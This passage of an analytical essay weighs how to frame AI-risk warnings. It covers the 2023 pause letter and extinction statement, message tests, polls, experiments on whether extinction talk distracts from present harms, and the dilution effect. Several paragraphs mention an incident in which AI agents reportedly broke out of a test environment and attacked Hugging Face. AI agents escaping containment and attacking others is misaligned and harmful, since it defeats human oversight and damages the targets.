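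Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected on different grounds. The letter had cited her research, in which she argued that present-day AI could already worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do this. Her argument links present systems to catastrophe without assuming a nonhuman mind, so it connects the parts of an umbrella message more definitely than the four questions did.

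### Replies from the organisers

Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. About the researchers who disliked being cited, he said a citation meant only that the Institute believed the person supported that sentence, not the whole letter. The Institute's FAQs listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to workers, weapons and environmental damage as harms that AI already caused. The Institute wrote that work on these harms and work on advanced AI were not "mutually exclusive".

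This answers the accusation that the Institute did not care about present harms. It doesn't address the disagreement about causes, because an organisation can care about underpaid workers and still propose a measure that does nothing for them. It also came too late to change the message. The letter did not name discrimination, and it had already been in the news for days when the FAQs did so on 31 March.

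Hendrycks, whose work the letter had also cited, defended its contents, telling Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. His own statement met much the same opposition when it appeared two months later. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that DAIR had reissued its March reply. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it distracted the public and regulators from AI's concrete harms. Hendrycks answered that it would be as reckless to attend only to present harms as to ignore them. Researchers have since run experiments on whether such warnings distract people.

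DAIR used one reply for both texts, which suggests that the pause letter had gained no goodwill there by naming more harms. But some people who work on AI ethics accepted a message that left out present harms. The signatories of the May statement included Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of 3,555 papers on the divide between safety and ethics research.

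### Why some of the public rejected the statement

Ordinary Americans who disagreed with the May statement gave different reasons. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked 1,101 people from an online panel whether they agreed and why. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

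The most common theme, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up especially often. Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought humans would keep control of AI or stressed its benefits (8.8% each). Only 2.9% brought up science fiction.

Many respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war, which the Center had used to make the risk sound serious. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Some took it as a claim that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war, and rejected it because they took nuclear war so seriously. Rethink Priorities warned that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but noted that someone can reject the comparison and still want action on AI. The comparison may also have helped by making clear that the statement concerned something far worse than job loss.

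The critics' main complaint, that extinction talk distracts from the harm AI companies do now, was not among the eight themes the researchers reported. A few comments came close to it. One respondent feared governments that would use AI against their own people more than any rogue system, and another thought AI ethics was undervalued. But the typical objector wanted the government to deal with the climate first, and was not a follower of Gebru or Bender.

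These reasons suggest that an umbrella message might persuade some objectors but not others. Someone who says AI is not yet a threat might reconsider after hearing about hiring software that employers already use. Someone who puts climate change first may consider biased hiring even less important than extinction, and so be unmoved by the longer list. Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to name other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%), so the longer list might persuade them least. These predictions are conjecture, since the researchers showed nobody a version that included other harms. They also cautioned that people may not know their own reasons, and that someone whose stated objection disappeared might find another.

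### Why the two texts are not an experiment

The two letters of 2023 made such different requests that their results are a poor test of the umbrella message. The Institute asked companies to give up six months of work, and anyone could see that they had not. The Center's short statement won the support of the heads of three leading AI companies and drew a response from Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who said his government was "looking very carefully" at it. But it asked the world to regard a risk as a priority, a request so general that it would be hard to tell if it had failed.

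The timing of the letters also mattered. In the two months between them, Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers, Altman told a Senate hearing that AI needed government intervention, and the three company heads met President Biden. An expert who thought it risky to sign anything in March might have felt safer by the end of May. The pause letter may have helped bring about this change, in which case its umbrella message contributed to the success of the narrow statement.

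The signature totals don't give a fair comparison either. The Institute reported 27,565 signatures by 5 May, while the Center launched with just over 350. But the Center first showed its sentence to a few prominent experts and then passed it on to the major laboratories, so its smaller total partly reflects whom it wanted to sign. The texts also differed in length, organiser and the comparisons they drew. Altman's signature on the Center's statement is weak evidence for the narrow wording, because the Institute's letter called for a six-month halt to his own company's training, and he probably wouldn't have signed that even if it had left out propaganda and jobs.

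## Which AI harms move the public in message tests?

A message test avoids some of the problems of comparing the two letters, because researchers can show the same people different wordings in the same week. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test in which jobs ranked first, children second and extinction risk last. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, ran the test on 20 and 21 October 2025 with the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The 1,063 American respondents chose the messages that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

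### How best-worst scaling works

The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction risk. They tested the messages with best-worst scaling, which pollsters also call MaxDiff. Respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling, rather than rating each one.

Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages drawn at random from the 18. Respondents therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

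When a respondent picks the most and least compelling of four messages, their answers show how they rank five of the six possible pairs. Suppose the messages are about lost jobs, harm to children, inequality and extinction, and the respondent picks children as most compelling and extinction as least. The message about children then ranks above the other three, and the messages about jobs and inequality both rank above the one about extinction, but the order of jobs and inequality is unknown.

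The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 3,500 times and people picked it as best 1,400 times and worst 700 times, it would score 0.2. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

Every question produces one best and one worst, so the pluses and minuses cancel out across the 18 messages. Some messages have to score above zero and others below, however many of them would persuade people to sign a petition. Extinction risk's low score means that it ranked below the other five themes, but an extinction message could still succeed if people saw it alone.

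The method's advantage is that respondents can't call everything important. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. describes a study from the same month in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns one at a time. On average, they were at least "somewhat concerned" about 15 of them, including superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything). The exception was the possibility that AI systems suffer.

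### Differences by age and vote

People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. Those aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 to messages about mental health. Messages about weapons did best among the oldest respondents and 2024 Trump voters. Messages about children did particularly well with women, but people without children also ranked them second.

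The abstract of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* overstates the detailed results when it calls extinction risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Extinction risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. A campaign aimed at students might therefore lose less by talking about extinction than one aimed at older adults.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower a theme's score. This happened with mental health, where a message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt reality did very badly. The other two mental health messages averaged zero. The three messages about children all did about equally well, which makes that theme's high score more trustworthy. The researchers concluded that theme mattered more than tactics such as storytelling or an appeal to consensus,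 but 18 short messages can't include many examples of each combination of theme and tactic.

The jobs theme may also be less useful than its first place suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about work but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The message test measured what people said would make them act, but didn't give them an action to take, such as signing a petition.

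The average American may be the wrong audience for these messages, since most people never join a campaign. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 groups by their attitudes. It recommended targeting two groups that were unusually willing to take civic action. The Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI a lot and worry mainly about their own jobs and finances. The World Guardians think their jobs are fairly safe but worry about AI in warfare and politics, its effects on relationships, scams, and the prospects of future generations.

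A narrow message about jobs seems right for the Urbanites. The World Guardians seem better suited to an umbrella message, because they already have many of the concerns it would list. But their response to an umbrella message is a guess, since each of the 18 messages covered only one theme.

### Why extinction messages scored badly

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing worldview, and they may play down or dismiss whatever reminded them.

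The test results don't fit this explanation very well. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. Children was one of the two strongest themes, even though focus groups discussing it repeatedly brought up teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. Even if people avoid only reminders of their own death, the weapons messages should have done worse.

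A second reason is that people underestimate compound growth. Few people would guess that something that doubles every month grows more than 4,000-fold in a year. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could compound too, and a listener who expects steady progress will find the warning far-fetched. This may explain why some people don't believe in extinction risk, but it can't explain why others believe in it and still give it little attention.

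The last of the three is the self-reference effect, which means that people remember information better, and engage with it more easily, when they can relate it to their own lives. An office worker can do this more easily with a message about lost jobs than with one about an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. The effect probably matters, but people often worry about what AI will do to others. In the study that Travis M. describes, 43% were more worried about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% were concerned about AI leaving young people with fewer job opportunities, and 56% about someone in their own family losing a job to AI within a year.

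These results fit better with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People without children can picture a teenager harmed by a chatbot, especially after seeing one in the news. Seismic's researchers found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that autumn, then rose in August 2025 amid coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Google's search figures are relative to the highest peak on the chart, so "close to zero" doesn't mean nobody was searching.

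If extinction messages do poorly mainly because people can't easily think of an example, they should do better once people have heard of a real AI system escaping control. In October 2025 there was no well-known example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups found catastrophic warnings more plausible after hearing about the incident. The October 2025 ranking may therefore be out of date.

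Seismic's researchers admit that they had no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to AI warnings. They also wanted a message that would mobilise the public, and they presented the test as validation of an argument that extinction warnings fail. But they said such warnings had moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see extinction risk come last.

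### Belief without priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

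By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but people who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue. The few who did may have been thinking of jobs or data centres.

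This challenges the assumption that people will demand action once they believe the warning, but it doesn't mean they don't care. A voter asked to name two issues might choose prices and health care and put AI third. She might also think that nothing she does will make a difference, or that extinction is likely only in the distant future, so she should worry about the rent first. The time frame does affect people's answers. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

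Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks AI's danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. He compared the situation to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If he is right, a crisis could quickly change a low ranking in June, and the change wouldn't be due to leaflets.

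AI also ranked low in other surveys. Blue Rose Research placed it 29th of 39 issues in early 2026 but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

Almost any concern looks smaller when people have to rank it or bring it up themselves. In Pew Research Center's autumn survey, 73% of Americans said they were very concerned about food and consumer prices. That September, only 13% named inflation or the high cost of living when asked an open question about the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026). The drop for AI is steeper, from the half who told Pew they were very concerned about its role in the economy to the 6% in The Argument's poll, but part of that drop comes from the change of question.

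### Why the polls disagree

Three months after The Argument's poll, extinction risk seemed to have become a majority concern. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* took its headline figure from a survey that Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks that figure down into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk, and 26% who saw a moderate one.

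The 63% therefore includes many people who chose "moderate". Without them the figure is 37%, which is close to the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in that autumn's ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, but ten points above The Argument's 27%. The summer's incidents may have raised the 37%, but it is hard to say how much opinion moved because one poll asked adults about risk and the other asked registered voters about likelihood.

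| Poll | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, reported by Common Dreams, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| Politico, reported by Blaze Media, September 2026 | A significant risk or near certainty | 37% |
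| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | AI is one of the voter's top two issues | 6% |

A campaigner could honestly quote the figures near the top of this table, which suggest that many people will listen to a warning about extinction, or the last figure, which suggests that few will base their vote on it.

People can say they are concerned about extinction even if they think it unlikely, so Rethink Priorities asked separately in 2023 how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, although 46% had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. It also found that worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to believing it would cause extinction. The researchers suggested that harms such as job loss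 are easier to imagine, but noted that a question about overall harm may simply capture many worries at once.

Pollsters also get different rankings because their surveys include different harms. In the study that Travis M. describes, the top three concerns were misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control, with jobs fourth. Jobs came first in Seismic's test, but that test had no theme for any of those three. The first study had no item on chatbots harming children, so it couldn't have reproduced Seismic's result for that theme.

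In each of those top three concerns, people use AI against other people. Americans showed the same preference when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked them to choose, with 52% more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A message about catastrophe might therefore do better if the culprit were a terrorist using an AI system rather than the system itself. But a campaigner who believes that loss of control is the main danger would then be warning people about a different danger.

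The 403 participants' answers also suggest a limit to how much support a longer list of harms can add. People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 (1 would be a perfect correlation). If the same people hold most of the worries, adding three harms to an extinction message won't bring in three new audiences. But some of that correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything, and a person with many worries may still need to hear about a particular one before acting.

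The wording of a question affects which policies people support as much as which harms they fear. In Politico's survey, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some support for a pause may therefore come from people who would have chosen a milder option if offered one.

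### Tests that measured something else

An extinction message did do well at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that estimates of the risk rose among the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event, most of all among those new to the subject. But they had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, was also an author of the study.

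This result is compatible with Seismic's ranking. The Harvard audience heard a talk, a two-sided conversation and answers to questions, while Seismic's respondents read one short message among four. The Harvard survey also measured belief, whereas Seismic asked what would make people act. An argument for extinction risk may convince people who spend an evening hearing it, even if a short message about extinction motivates fewer people than one about jobs. That would favour using extinction warnings in lectures and long interviews, and other themes in advertisements.

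The strongest recent evidence for the jobs theme comes from Blue Rose Research, which combined experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. In its example, the speaker predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, accuses large corporations of planning to keep the profits, and promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing, paid for by those corporations. But a viewer could be persuaded to vote for a Democrat without wanting safety tests for AI. The example also combines a threat, a villain and a remedy, so it is unclear whether viewers responded to the fear of losing jobs or the promise of free health care.

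British research suggests that these other parts of a message matter. For Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, respondents rated how persuasive five policy messages were as they heard them. The strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should happen next. This complicates any ranking of themes. If the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement lost to the Blue Rose script in a test, extinction might be a weak theme, or the statement might have lost only because it names neither a culprit nor a remedy.

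## Do warnings of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 letters said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI companies already do. If they are right, a campaigner who warns only of extinction reduces the help available to people such as job applicants rejected by biased software.

That help could run short in several ways. The public might worry less about her, newspapers might give her case less space, foundations might fund less research on biased software, or legislators might spend their time on something else. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, voters could be as worried about biased hiring as ever while the one committee that might act on it spends months on runaway AI.

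All four are hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. Suppose foundations gave $10 million for research on bias one year and $12 million two years later. If they would have given $15 million without the extinction warnings, the warnings cost that research $3 million even though its funding rose. The trend in funding therefore can't by itself prove or refute the distraction argument.

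*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument as critics make it in the media. Critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They add that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. Almost none of this depends on what ordinary people worry about, so a critic could accept that the public is not distracted and keep most of the argument.

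### Three experiments with headlines

The claim that extinction warnings draw the public's concern away from present harms is the best tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

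One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi's main results cover three ratings: whether AI could cause an outcome (capability), how likely the outcome was within ten years (likelihood), and how much it would matter if it happened (impact). The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses (the researchers had registered 69 in advance). A dash means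 they reported no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, extinction-type risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability, extinction-type risks (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability, present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, present harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

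The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, though only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for six of the seven present harms also rose, although only one of those rises remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

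The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. The distraction argument predicts such a drop, but this one narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), and Study 3 did not reproduce it. The P value in Study 3 implies a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, from about −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as large as Study 2's therefore looks unlikely among the people in Study 3, but a very small one remains possible.

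The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Study 2's participants were half British and each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while Study 3's were all American and rated every statement. Either difference might explain the gap. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading and a weaker claim than the one in their article's title.

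### Were people more worried about present harms?

The other main finding, from Study 3, was that participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought present harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

None of the three ratings measured how worried respondents were, although Gilardi describes them as "much more worried about present risks" in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Biased decisions and misinformation were already happening in 2024, so anyone who followed the news should have rated them more likely than the end of humanity within ten years. The equal impact ratings are stranger, since extinction would kill everyone. Some respondents may have based their ratings on the impact they could picture.

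The finding is consistent with the polls in which more Americans saw a high risk of job losses than of extinction. It doesn't show how people would divide their concern if they had to choose. An extinction campaigner can still argue that a small chance of everyone dying deserves more worry than a near certainty of bad hiring software.

### What five headlines can't show

The participants read a handful of short texts once. Critics of extinction warnings were worried about months of news coverage, during which journalists stop calling the people who study biased software. Reading a few texts might have no measurable effect even if a year of such coverage did. The fieldwork also ended in June 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The risk of catastrophe might draw more concern away from present harms once people have seen a real attack by AI agents than when they knew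 of the risk only from headlines.

The experiment also can't detect whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms, because it compares people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. A newspaper editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a woman rejected by a hiring program. Readers then never develop whatever concern the dropped story would have caused, even if the extinction story doesn't reduce the concern they already had.

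Distraction may also be less likely to show up in what people worry about than in what they pay attention to. Psychology's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people who grow more worried about one threat worry less about others. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested this when COVID-19 arrived, using surveys, news and Twitter data from the United States, Italy and China. As worry about the virus and attention to it rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

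British data show the same split. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a lockdown. Their views on the seriousness of climate change hardly changed, and 55% called it a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, while 33% said the reverse. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets that mentioned climate fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

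Earlier research had found that the 2008 recession displaced worry about climate change, but Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change may since have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. If that explanation is right, concern about AI's present harms would be easier to displace, because few people had worried about biased algorithms for that long when Hoes and Gilardi ran their study. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

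*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, affect generalization, in which worry about one threat increases worry about others. This seems likelier when the threats have a common source, as AI harms do, and the rise in Study 1's ratings of present harms fits the hypothesis. But if attention is scarce and worry is not, the critics could be right that extinction warnings draw the attention of newspapers and parliaments away from present harms, and Hoes and Gilardi would still have found the same results.

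### Did extinction fill the newspapers?

Extinction was a minor subject in press coverage of AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job loss and political manipulation, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, and only 7.2% covered existential risks.

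These figures rule out the strongest version of the press claim, that extinction talk displaced coverage of everything else, but a milder version could still be true. The researchers averaged nearly three years together, so a few weeks of saturation in the spring of 2023 would barely change the average. They also counted articles without regard to prominence, so a front-page warning from Geoffrey Hinton counts the same as a paragraph about privacy on page 20.

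The percentages are approximate too. The researchers used a language model to sort the articles' contents, and when they checked 1,060 summaries, they found 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. They also lost most of the articles they wanted, many of them because of paywalls. The percentages also depend on the choice of categories. In a second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), 20% of American articles fell under AI safety, failures and limitations, but that category included both warnings of human extinction and complaints that ChatGPT's safeguards break easily.

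### Money and lawmakers' time

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found few signs that interest in present harms had fallen after the two open letters. Google searches for most of the AI ethics researchers and organisations he tracked held steady or grew. He also estimated how searches about extinction affected searches for other AI topics. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero, though searches for copyright seemed to fall and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, seemed to rise.

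Grants did not stop either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to DAIR, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, was among the best-known critics of extinction talk. The foundation's previous grant to DAIR was $1 million over three years, so the yearly amount rose.

However, this evidence ends in November 2023, and foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of the money may reflect opinions formed before either letter. ChatGPT had also increased interest in AI generally, which could hide a loss of support for AI ethics. Grunewald acknowledged that his statistical model left out other influences on what people search for. He also worked in AI governance and placed himself nearer to the extinction side. His figures make a sudden collapse in support for AI ethics implausible, but they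 can't show whether its share of the money shrank.

The British House of Lords shared the critics' fear, warning that exaggerated concerns about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Extinction warnings did reach officials. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that a speech to the European Parliament took up the Center for AI Safety's warning, and that a year later the European Commission chose Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI.

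Swoboda and colleagues see little support for the argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. They point out that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The examples Swoboda and colleagues give are better evidence about laws than about how legislators use their time. The bill that Newsom vetoed had already passed the legislature, whose members could have used that time to work on regulating hiring software. The 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park did emphasise extinction risk, which Swoboda and colleagues justify by arguing that international meetings suit global problems. They also concede that some trade-offs exist, since a regulator worried about bias may want developers to clean their training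 data, which may do little against a system that escapes control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. A critic might have chosen different examples, though that doesn't make theirs wrong.

Arvind Narayanan, who in 2023 accused the pause letter of ignoring the real risks, has since said he was wrong to think that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. He changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published. In his view, the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, though they seldom choose to work together. This is one observer's judgement, but it carries more weight than the same opinion from someone who had feared extinction all along.

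No later experiment seems to have settled whether extinction warnings distract institutions from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, still cites Hoes and Gilardi as the evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but treats it as an open question whether they divert funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

### One message or two?

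Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that the two worries don't compete, but it doesn't show that a campaigner can safely put both in one leaflet. The experiments tested how reading about one worry affects the other, and no group read extinction headlines and present-harm headlines together. A leaflet that covers both raises further questions, such as whether the weaker item dilutes the stronger one or whether readers remember the leaflet's request.

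The result may remove a reason for grouping the harms. If warning about extinction made people care less about biased hiring, an extinction group would have a duty to the victims of biased hiring to mention them, and an ethics group would have grounds to insist. If the warnings have no such effect, each group can campaign separately without making the other's supporters less concerned. Two narrow messages could then work as well as one umbrella message, or better, since each group could choose its own audience and make a demand that fits its own harm.

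Deciding between them would take a different experiment. Some participants would read one message that combines the two dangers, and others would read two separate messages of the same total length, one on each danger, with the same request at the end. Researchers would then compare how many people in each group signed a petition for the testing law, and how many could say a week later what it was for. The distraction argument leaves out an extinction campaigner's worry that people who hear about extinction and lost jobs together will remember the jobs. To test that, researchers would also need groups that read only one of the messages.

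## Does adding more arguments strengthen a message or dilute it?

A campaigner who adds job loss to an extinction leaflet gives readers one more reason to support a testing law. This should make the leaflet more persuasive if readers add up the reasons, but if they average them, a weak reason can lower their opinion of the whole leaflet. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and irrelevant information can cause it too. Experiments suggest that clearly weak arguments can dilute a message and that moderately strong ones usually help it, though several of the best-known results come from small samples.

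### Adding and averaging

Suppose an office clerk scores each argument for the testing law from 0 (no reason to support it) to 10 (completely convincing). If she adds, an argument worth 8 and another worth 2 make a case worth 10. The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed in the 1960s that people who form an impression of someone average what they know instead. His averaging model can also include the opinion they started with:

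> J = (w₀s₀ + Σwᵢsᵢ) / (w₀ + Σwᵢ)

J is the clerk's judgement after she reads the leaflet, s₀ is her earlier view of the law, and w₀ is the weight she gives that view. Each argument has a strength sᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and Σ sums over all the arguments. Suppose she starts with no support for the law (s₀ = 0) and gives her earlier view and every argument a weight of 1.

| Strength of the arguments | Result if she adds | Result if she averages |
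|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | (0 + 8) / 2 = 4 |
| 8 and 5 | 13 | (0 + 8 + 5) / 3 = 4.33 |
| 8 and 2 | 10 | (0 + 8 + 2) / 3 = 3.33 |

The argument worth 5 helps even though it is weaker than the first, because her judgement after the first is only 4. Let J be her judgement so far and W the total weight behind it. By the formula, a new argument of strength s and weight w changes her judgement to (WJ + ws) / (W + w), which differs from J by w(s − J) / (W + w). Since the weights are positive, a new argument raises her support only if its strength s is greater than J, the judgement she has already reached.

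This makes long lists risky. Three arguments worth 8 would bring the clerk's score to 6, and adding the argument worth 5, which raised her score earlier, would then lower it to 5.8.

Under the rule, extinction may also be the harm that dilutes an umbrella message. If the clerk scores job loss at 8 and extinction at 2, a leaflet about jobs brings her to 4, and adding extinction reduces that to 3.33. The extinction campaigner may still prefer the longer leaflet, because one about extinction alone would bring the clerk only to 1. Someone who dreads extinction and thinks warnings about job loss are exaggerated would give the opposite scores. So even if Hendrycks's remark about diluting the message applied to harms as well as remedies, it wouldn't settle which harm to leave out.

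### Irrelevant details

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied. As Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability*, people drew strong conclusions when told he studied 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also learned something useless, such as how many plants he kept, they made more moderate predictions.

Whether a present harm is irrelevant in this sense depends on what the reader is judging. Biased hiring software is a reason to support a testing law, but a reader estimating the chance of human extinction may find it no more informative than the plants. An umbrella message could therefore increase a reader's support for the law while lowering her estimate of the extinction risk.

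Tetlock and Boettger gave similar tasks to 160 students and put some of them under pressure to justify their views. Useless details diluted the predictions of the students under pressure more than those of the others. Useful evidence, such as that the student they were judging found his courses boring, also affected their predictions more. A senator's aide who has to defend her advice may read a campaigner's briefing in the same way, giving some weight to everything in it, including the padding.

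Psychologists disagree about why useless details change people's predictions. Nisbett and his co-authors thought that people compare the student with their picture of someone who gets bad grades, and that extra details make him a poorer match. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that this depends on the detail, and that a detail typical of bad students could even make the prediction more extreme. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to listeners assuming that a speaker tells them only what is relevant, and so trying to use it.

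The original effect may also be fragile. Tetlock and Boettger had only 10 people in each condition. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the grades task in a preregistered study of 796 people and did not find the effect. The original result is therefore poor evidence for keeping job loss out of an extinction warning.

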